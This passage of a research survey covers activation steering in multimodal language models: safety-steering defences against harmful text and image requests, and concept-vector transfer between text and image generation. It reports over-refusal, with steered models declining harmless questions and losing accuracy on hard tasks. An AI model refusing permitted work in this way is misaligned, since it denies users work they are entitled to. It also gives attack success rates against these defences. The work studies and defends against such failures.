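Subtracting $h_0$ matters because activations cluster far from zero. Take $v = (1,0)$, $h_0 = (10,2)$ and a harmless activation $(9,5)$. The activation's cosine similarity with $v$ is 0.87, which would trigger strong steering. Subtracting $h_0$ gives $(-1,3)$, whose cosine similarity with $v$ is negative, so the method applies no steering.

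ASTRA changed MM-Vet scores by between −2.1 and +1.2 points on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. Scores on harmless XSTest prompts worded to resemble dangerous ones stayed the same or rose slightly. ASTRA added almost no running time. It reduced harmful answers under attack on all three models, though by less when the attack took the defence into account.

The strength $\alpha$ still needs tuning for each model. When *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) applied ASTRA to four models of similar size, the chosen strengths ranged from 5 to 50 and the chosen layers from 12 to 20. Higher strengths made the models safer but less useful.

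AutoSteer instead makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to steer. In *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute difference vectors from pairs of safe and toxic sentences, and use them only to choose the layer where the vectors are most similar to each other. At that layer they train a small network, the probe, to estimate the probability that a request is toxic. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, AutoSteer steers with a learned matrix, which changes the scores of the output words to make a standard refusal more likely.

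The table compares AutoSteer with applying the same matrix to every request. The first three rows give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, and the last row gives accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs.

| Test | LLaVA-OneVision: none | Always on | AutoSteer | Chameleon: none | Always on | AutoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text (VLSafe) | 60.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 67.8 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
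| Harmful picture | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 29.3 | 43.7 |
| Harmful text and picture | 30.0 | 1.2 | 9.6 | 56.1 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| RealWorldQA accuracy | 61.8 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

AutoSteer's gate relies on a probe to detect harm, but no layer of Chameleon gave a probe that could detect harmful pictures, so steering often failed to switch on. On LLaVA-OneVision, the gate recovered five correct answers out of 500 on RealWorldQA compared with constant steering, but allowed 42 more harmful answers out of 500 when both text and picture were harmful. That gain looks too small to justify the extra harmful answers, though accuracy on RealWorldQA may not reflect the damage that constant steering does to longer conversations.

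Other results show more clearly why a gate can be necessary. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to move activations along a difference-of-means refusal vector. Without protection for permitted questions, the model declined 97% of them, along with 95% of the forbidden ones. With a learned gate and a penalty for altering permitted activations, it declined 0.5% of permitted questions and still 95% of forbidden ones. But whether a question was permitted depended on its school subject, and telling biology from other subjects is probably easier than telling a harmful request from a harmless one on the same topic.

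### A trained module in place of a vector

A gate controls whether a request is steered, but a fixed vector still pushes every steered request the same way. *Learning to Steer* points out that a safe answer may mean refusing an illegal request but referring a medical one to an expert, so its method computes a separate shift for each input.

SteerVLM, by Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), goes further and replaces the vector with a trained module about 0.14% the size of the model. The user writes two opposed prompts, such as "Bright colors are energizing" and "Bright colors are overwhelming". At each layer, the module changes the activation $x$ to

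$$z = x + \lambda\, g \odot c,$$

where a small attention network computes the change $c$ from $x$ and the activations for the two prompts. The gate $g$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. If $c$ and $g$ were the same for every token, this would be ordinary steering.

A judge model gave SteerVLM 0.71 out of 1 for describing pictures with a requested slant, while the best fixed vector, a difference of means, scored 0.57. SteerVLM had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on a dataset of about 61,000 pictures, while each fixed vector came from 150 examples in the same dataset. SteerVLM also raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE questions from 84.5% to 86.4%. Sivakumar and colleagues did not test refusal, so it is unknown whether SteerVLM would make a better safety filter than a gated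 vector.

### Is a refusal direction from text enough?

Harmful text is easier to collect than harmful pictures, so a direction computed from text alone would be convenient. Wang and colleagues found that steering with text-derived refusal vectors made models refuse more requests of every kind. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found the same problem and a simple way to reduce it.

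MARS starts with 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions. It subtracts the average activation for accepted instructions from the average for declined ones and scales the result to length 1, giving $d$. In Gemma 3, activations for pictures pointed strongly towards refusal whether the picture was safe or not. MARS therefore subtracts $\mu$, the average activation for 128 randomly coloured images with no content, from each activation. Eight such images worked nearly as well. Subtracting $\mu$ resembles the correction for CLIP's modality gap, which subtracts an average to remove whatever all pictures share.

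If $(h-\mu)\cdot d$ is positive, MARS adds $r\,d$ to the activation, where $r$ is the distance to the nearer of the two text averages. Otherwise it adds nothing. MARS chooses one layer using text data and steers only while the model generates the first token of its answer.

The table shows how often five models from 2025 and 2026 refused to describe safe and unsafe pictures, before and after steering. MMMU-Pro is a test of college-level questions with pictures.

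| Model | Safe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused, without $\mu$ | Unsafe pictures refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 4.0% | 18.2% → 43.3% | 26.5% → 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 99.2% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 34.8% → 34.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 63.9% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.8% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 39.3% → 39.3% |
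| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 5.3% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 35.6% → 24.5% |

Text can thus supply a useful direction, but the reference point has to come from pictures. In tests against attacks, MARS raised refusal on every model, by widely varying amounts. It even helped LLaVA-1.5 13B, which had refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text instructions. Training on harmful pictures did not reliably do better. SASA, which uses such data, made Gemma 3 refuse 90% of unsafe pictures but also 71% of safe ones, and made Qwen3-VL refuse only 20% of unsafe ones.

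The results for Gemma 3 seem to contradict those behind ShiftDC, where pictures moved activations towards the safe side. But the two groups studied different models. Zou, Kang and colleagues also compared a picture with its caption, while D'Incà and colleagues measured where activations for pictures lay relative to a refusal direction. Before steering, Gemma 3 refused almost no safe pictures, so activations that pointed towards refusal were evidently not enough to make it refuse. A correction designed for the shift in one model may therefore be wrong for another.

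With MARS, the models still described between 22% and 57% of the unsafe pictures. Not all of these descriptions are failures, since a content moderator might have good reason to want a violent picture described.

### Harmless questions that models decline

A low refusal rate on easy requests can hide over-refusal elsewhere. With MARS, Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of safe pictures, yet it lost 11 points on MMMU-Pro and nearly 13 on the related MMMU test. D'Incà and colleagues call this over-refusal modest, but the loss is large for a model meant for difficult questions. Over-refusal tests need to include difficult ordinary tasks as well as picture descriptions.

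Counting set phrases also mixes up different kinds of refusal. The list used for MARS includes "I cannot" and "I am unable to", which a model might also write when a label is too blurred to read. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) separates the two cases with harmless questions that can't be answered from the picture. If a model cites safety when it declines one of these, it has applied an instruction about harmful requests to a harmless one. The paper computes its refusal direction from answered and declined questions of this kind, so the contrast contains no harmful requests. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) likewise computes a direction from Qwen3-VL's answers and refusals on VQA-v2, a set of ordinary questions about photographs, to test whether that direction controls refusals caused by safety training.

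## Moving one direction between text and image generation

Gan and colleagues used vectors computed from text to improve models' answers about images, but those models could generate only text. Models that also generate images allow a harder test, in which researchers compute a direction from text and add it during image generation, or compute one from images and add it during text generation. Zeng and colleagues tried both in unified multimodal models. Vectors from text steered image generation about as well as vectors from images, but vectors from images were only about two thirds as effective as vectors from text at steering text generation.

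### Same weights, same recipe, same concepts

Separate studies can't easily show whether the linear contrast works better in text or in images. Studies of an honesty vector in a Llama model and an age vector in FLUX, for example, differ in concept, network design, training data and scoring method.

A unified model removes most of these differences. Zeng and colleagues chose three that treat text and images as one sequence of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ and predict each token from the ones before it:

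$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The weights $\theta$ are the same for both kinds of token, so a vector can move from one to the other without conversion.

The models are UniAR (8 billion parameters), Liquid (7 billion) and Emu3.5 (34 billion). UniAR's image tokens come from a vision encoder aligned with language, so they already reflect what the picture shows. Liquid and Emu3.5 use image tokens from tokenizers trained to reconstruct pixels.

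### How the test works

Zeng and colleagues tested eight concepts: emotion (sad or happy), age, cleanness, chaos, size, depth (far or near), position (left or right) and colour (blue or red). For each concept, they used 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of images. Both images in a pair are edits of the same neutral picture, so any trace that editing always leaves should appear in both and mostly cancel out of the concept vector.

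They compute a difference of means at every layer, using the last token for sentences and the average over all tokens for images, and scale it to length 1. They add it to four consecutive layers, or eight in Emu3.5, which is about twice as deep. These layers lie around one quarter, one half or three quarters of the way through the network. A vector from either text or images can steer either modality, which gives four settings. A vector is native if it comes from the modality it steers, and transferred if it comes from the other one.

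Each concept has 20 test prompts that favour neither pole. For images, the prompt describes a scene, such as a traffic cone in an empty parking lot. For text, the model has to describe its day in the city and mention the same subject. Zeng and colleagues chose this request after finding that other requests left the model too little freedom for steering to show.

The judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, says whether the steered or the unsteered output shows more of one pole, chosen at random. A wrong answer or a tie scores 0. The average over the 20 prompts is the concept rate. Plotting it against steering strength gives a curve, and the area under that curve (AUC), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, summarises how well the vector works. Recovery compares the transferred vector with the native one:

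$$\text{Rec}_{\text{img}} = \frac{\text{AUC}(\text{text} \to \text{image})}{\text{AUC}(\text{image} \to \text{image})}, \qquad \text{Rec}_{\text{txt}} = \frac{\text{AUC}(\text{image} \to \text{text})}{\text{AUC}(\text{text} \to \text{text})}.$$

If the native vector has an AUC of 0.8 and the transferred one 0.6, recovery is 0.75.

### Which concepts transfer

The table gives recovery averaged over the three models and three layer ranges, starting with the concepts whose image vectors work best on text.

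| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Emotion transfers best, with 0.95 in both directions. Size transfers well from text to images but poorly from images to text. The editing instructions may be partly responsible, because "large" and "near" both make the subject fill more of the frame. The image vector for size could therefore partly represent closeness, which would not help the model write about large things.

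The left-right concept hardly transferred, but its native vectors mostly failed too. Zeng and colleagues excluded cases with a native AUC below 0.2, which for this concept removed seven of the nine combinations of model and layer range in each direction. The concept is difficult for this method because averaging over all image tokens discards much of the information about where the subject is, and adding the same vector to every token does not single out one side of the picture.

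These omissions also raise the overall means slightly, because the worst concept is included in only two of the nine cases. Giving all eight concepts equal weight would lower the means from 1.04 to 0.94 and from 0.68 to 0.62.

The averages hide a large difference between models:

| Model | Layers | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Early | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| UniAR | Middle | 0.84 | 0.74 |
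| UniAR | Late | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Emu3.5 | Early | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Emu3.5 | Middle | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Emu3.5 | Late | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Liquid | Early | 1.07 | 0.37 |
| Liquid | Middle | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Liquid | Late | 1.24 | 0.91 |

In UniAR, vectors transfer about equally well from text to images and from images to text. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors work nearly as well on text as text vectors do, but only in the late layers.

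Text vectors work best on images in the middle layers of all three models. This fits a finding from *Uni-X*, which proposes a new architecture, that text and image training pull shared weights in conflicting directions mainly in the early and late layers. But it can't explain why image vectors work best on text in UniAR's early layers and in the late layers of the other two models.

### Why a recovery above 1 can be a bad sign

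Liquid's recovery of 1.29 is high mostly because its image vectors steer images poorly, not because its text vectors steer them unusually well. In the middle layers, native image steering has an AUC of 0.83 in UniAR but only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. Multiplying these figures by the average recoveries gives a rough AUC for the text vectors of 0.70 in UniAR, 0.54 in Emu3.5 and 0.55 in Liquid, so UniAR has the strongest steering despite the lowest recovery.

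A second measure, which doesn't use the judge, gave consistent results. Zeng and colleagues compared each steered image with two edited versions of the unsteered one, such as a happy copy and a sad copy, and scored its position between them from 0 to 100. UniAR's images moved furthest, while those from Emu3.5 and Liquid moved only a few points, regardless of the kind of vector.

The emotion and left–right image vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid are also noisy. When Zeng and colleagues split the pairs into random halves and computed a vector from each, the two vectors nearly always had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91, but for these image vectors it was between 0.45 and 0.84. The emotion vectors are probably noisy because averaging over the whole picture dilutes a change confined to the face.

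The native vectors give the most direct comparison between the two modalities. They steered images better than text in UniAR, and text better than images in Emu3.5 and Liquid, so the linear contrast is not inherently weaker in images. The kind of image token may matter more, but the three models also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't establish that.

The scores have some other weaknesses:

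- **The judge.** Its agreement with human raters (a kappa of 0.62 on 320 pairs) leaves room for error. A judge that guessed and never called a tie would also give a useless vector a concept rate of 50%. The real floor is probably much lower, since most native left–right vectors had an AUC below 0.2.
- **Strength ranges.** Zeng and colleagues set a separate range for each model and setting, reaching slightly past the point where outputs break down. On images, the maximum strength was 10 for native vectors and 15 for transferred ones in UniAR, 1.5 and 5 in Emu3.5, and 0.5 and 1.5 in Liquid. A recovery of 1 therefore means that the text vector works as well once someone has tuned its strength, not that it works as well at the same strength.
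- **Broken text.** The concept rate for text peaks at 40% of the maximum strength, where fluency is about three quarters of normal, and fluency collapses beyond that. Three of the five strengths on each side lie in that region, and the judge has instructions to ignore quality. Recovery on text therefore depends partly on outputs that nobody would want. Images hold up better, with about 90% of their normal coherence at 60% of the maximum.

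Despite these reservations, the result is useful because sentence pairs are much easier to make than image pairs and, in Emu3.5 and Liquid, also give better vectors for steering images. In a test on text generation, no weighted average of the text and image vectors beat the text vector alone by more than the noise in the judge's scores.

### Separate regions, similar directions

These models keep text and images apart internally, even though both share the same weights. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) found that Chameleon and Emu3, two earlier unified models, keep text and image tokens in separate regions. Information from an image reaches the text mainly through a single token that marks the end of the image. The paper's final version adds that the separation is greater in models trained from scratch to generate text and images than in models adapted from language models.

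Zeng and colleagues measured the same separation between images and text. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image is 53 times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. The ratio is 203 in Emu3.5 and 210 in Liquid.

These ratios overstate the gap somewhat. The happy and sad images are copies of the same pictures with only the expression changed, so their averages are necessarily close. For cleanness, where the edit alters most of the scene, UniAR's ratio is 10. Zeng and colleagues also compare an average over image tokens with the last token of a sentence, which would differ to some extent even without a modality gap. The separation between single tokens is milder. In UniAR, the average cosine similarity is 0.75 between two random text tokens, 0.74 between two image tokens, and 0.65 between a text token and an image token.

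Yet the happy-minus-sad vectors from the two modalities have a cosine similarity of 0.47. Subtraction cancels whatever is constant within a modality, as with the modality gap in CLIP. Suppose the average sad sentence is at (0,0) and the average happy one at (1,0), while the average sad image is at (30,40) and the average happy one at (31,42). The happy image is about 2.2 units from the sad image and 52 from the happy sentence, so it is 23 times closer to the sad image. But the happy-minus-sad differences, (1,0) for text and (1,2) for images, have a cosine similarity of 0.45.

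In UniAR, the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors was 0.60 for colour, 0.31 for age, 0.20 for cleanness and 0.14 for chaos. For size, depth and position it was close to zero. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so even 0.14 is well above chance.

A text vector can work on images even when it has little similarity to the image vector for the same concept. The text and image vectors for emotions have a cosine similarity of 0.02 in Liquid's middle layers and 0.09 in Emu3.5, but the text vectors still recover 1.03 and 1.18 of the native effect on images. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found the same in Qwen3-VL, which reads images but doesn't generate them, and where the cosine similarity was about 0.24. Adding the text vectors to image tokens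 raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 on one set of photographs and 4.77 on another, close to the effect of the image vectors.

Zeng and colleagues report a moderate correlation of 0.38 between cosine similarity and recovery across all models, layer ranges and concepts except left–right. Most of the evidence for this link comes from UniAR, where the correlation for text vectors on images is 0.76, and rises to 0.80 when the transferred vector's own AUC replaces the recovery ratio. For image vectors on text, the same change lowers the correlation from 0.69 to 0.35 in Liquid and from 0.47 to 0.04 in Emu3.5, so those correlations depend largely on how well the native vectors worked.

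### Formal clothes and blurry sentences

Text and images can both clearly express emotion and colour. Zeng and colleagues also examined concepts in UniAR that belong mainly to one modality.

They built the formality vector by contrasting sentences such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". It worked as intended in text, where an email to a friend began with "Dear" instead of "Hey". They then added the vector to image tokens, using prompts that mentioned neither clothes nor style. Towards the formal end, people wore suits, laundry lay in neat stacks, shoes became dress shoes and a menu became plain and typeset. Towards the informal end, the scenes became warmer and more cluttered. At high strengths, the pictures washed out at the formal end and turned into illustrations at the informal end.

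The sentence pairs didn't mention suits, so the model must connect formal language with formal objects, either because it represents a general idea of formality or because the two often occur together in its training data. The pictures are consistent with both explanations.

They moved the resolution direction the other way, from images to text. They reduced pictures to 48 by 48 pixels, computed the difference vector from the originals and added it while the model wrote. Steering towards low resolution made the descriptions short and vague. One 36-word answer mentioned "a blurry view of the city" and continued "I'm not sure what I'm doing". Without steering, the answer had 65 words of specific detail. Other vectors of the same magnitude, including random ones, produced answers of 57 to 73 words, so the shortening is specific to this direction. The vector may put the model into the state it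 is normally in after processing an unclear picture.

Camera height transferred much less well. The image vector moved the viewpoint of generated pictures cleanly from above the subject to near the floor. In text, it raised the probability of "below" after "The shot was taken from" from 3.7% to 12.8%, but "below" never became the most probable word. These are selected examples from one model, so they show that such transfer can occur but not how common it is.

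### Wang and Li's one-way result

Wang and Li (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?*. According to Zeng and colleagues, Wang and Li's text vectors transferred well to image generation, but their image vectors had little effect on text. Several differences between the studies may explain the disagreement.

Wang and Li worked mainly with BAGEL, which has largely separate weights for generating text and images. According to *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025), BAGEL writes text one token at a time but generates an image in parallel, and is trained with a different loss for each. According to *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026), it uses only a shared text module to understand pictures, but both that module and a private one to generate them. A vector from the text module can therefore influence an image by a route the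 model normally uses, whereas a vector from the private module comes from a part of the network that BAGEL doesn't use to write text.

Wang and Li computed both kinds of vector from minimal differences between text inputs, while Zeng and colleagues computed their image vectors from edited pictures. Images generated from contrasting prompts can differ in more than the intended concept.

Wang and Li scored answers to closed questions, whereas Zeng and colleagues let the model write freely. A vector can shift the tone of a description but be too weak to change the answer to a closed question. In UniAR, the camera-height vector left the answer to "Was the shot taken from above or below?" unchanged at every strength.

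BAGEL's separate weights can't fully explain the limited transfer, because Wang and Li also found it in autoregressive models, which generate images token by token. The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zeng and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the early and middle layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, and only UniAR transfers about equally well in both directions. They also tried BAGEL but dropped it because diffusion complicated the experiments and they doubted how unified the model was. Running their edited pictures and free-text prompts on BAGEL would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in methods.

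Other work on unified models finds that abilities don't always carry over between generating images and understanding or describing them. *Modal Aphasia* reports that leading models can reproduce famous film artwork almost perfectly but get crucial details wrong when asked to describe it in words. According to studies cited in *UMM-JEPA* (2026), training a model to understand images helps it generate them, but training it on generation doesn't consistently improve its understanding.

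Facts edited in text, however, mostly fail to appear in generated images. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* traces this to a bottleneck between the parts of the model that handle language and generate images. Prompting the models with the worst bottleneck to write out the relevant facts before generating an image nearly tripled their image accuracy. Steering avoids the bottleneck by adding the vector directly to the image tokens, which may be why a direction derived from text can change an image when an edited fact does not.
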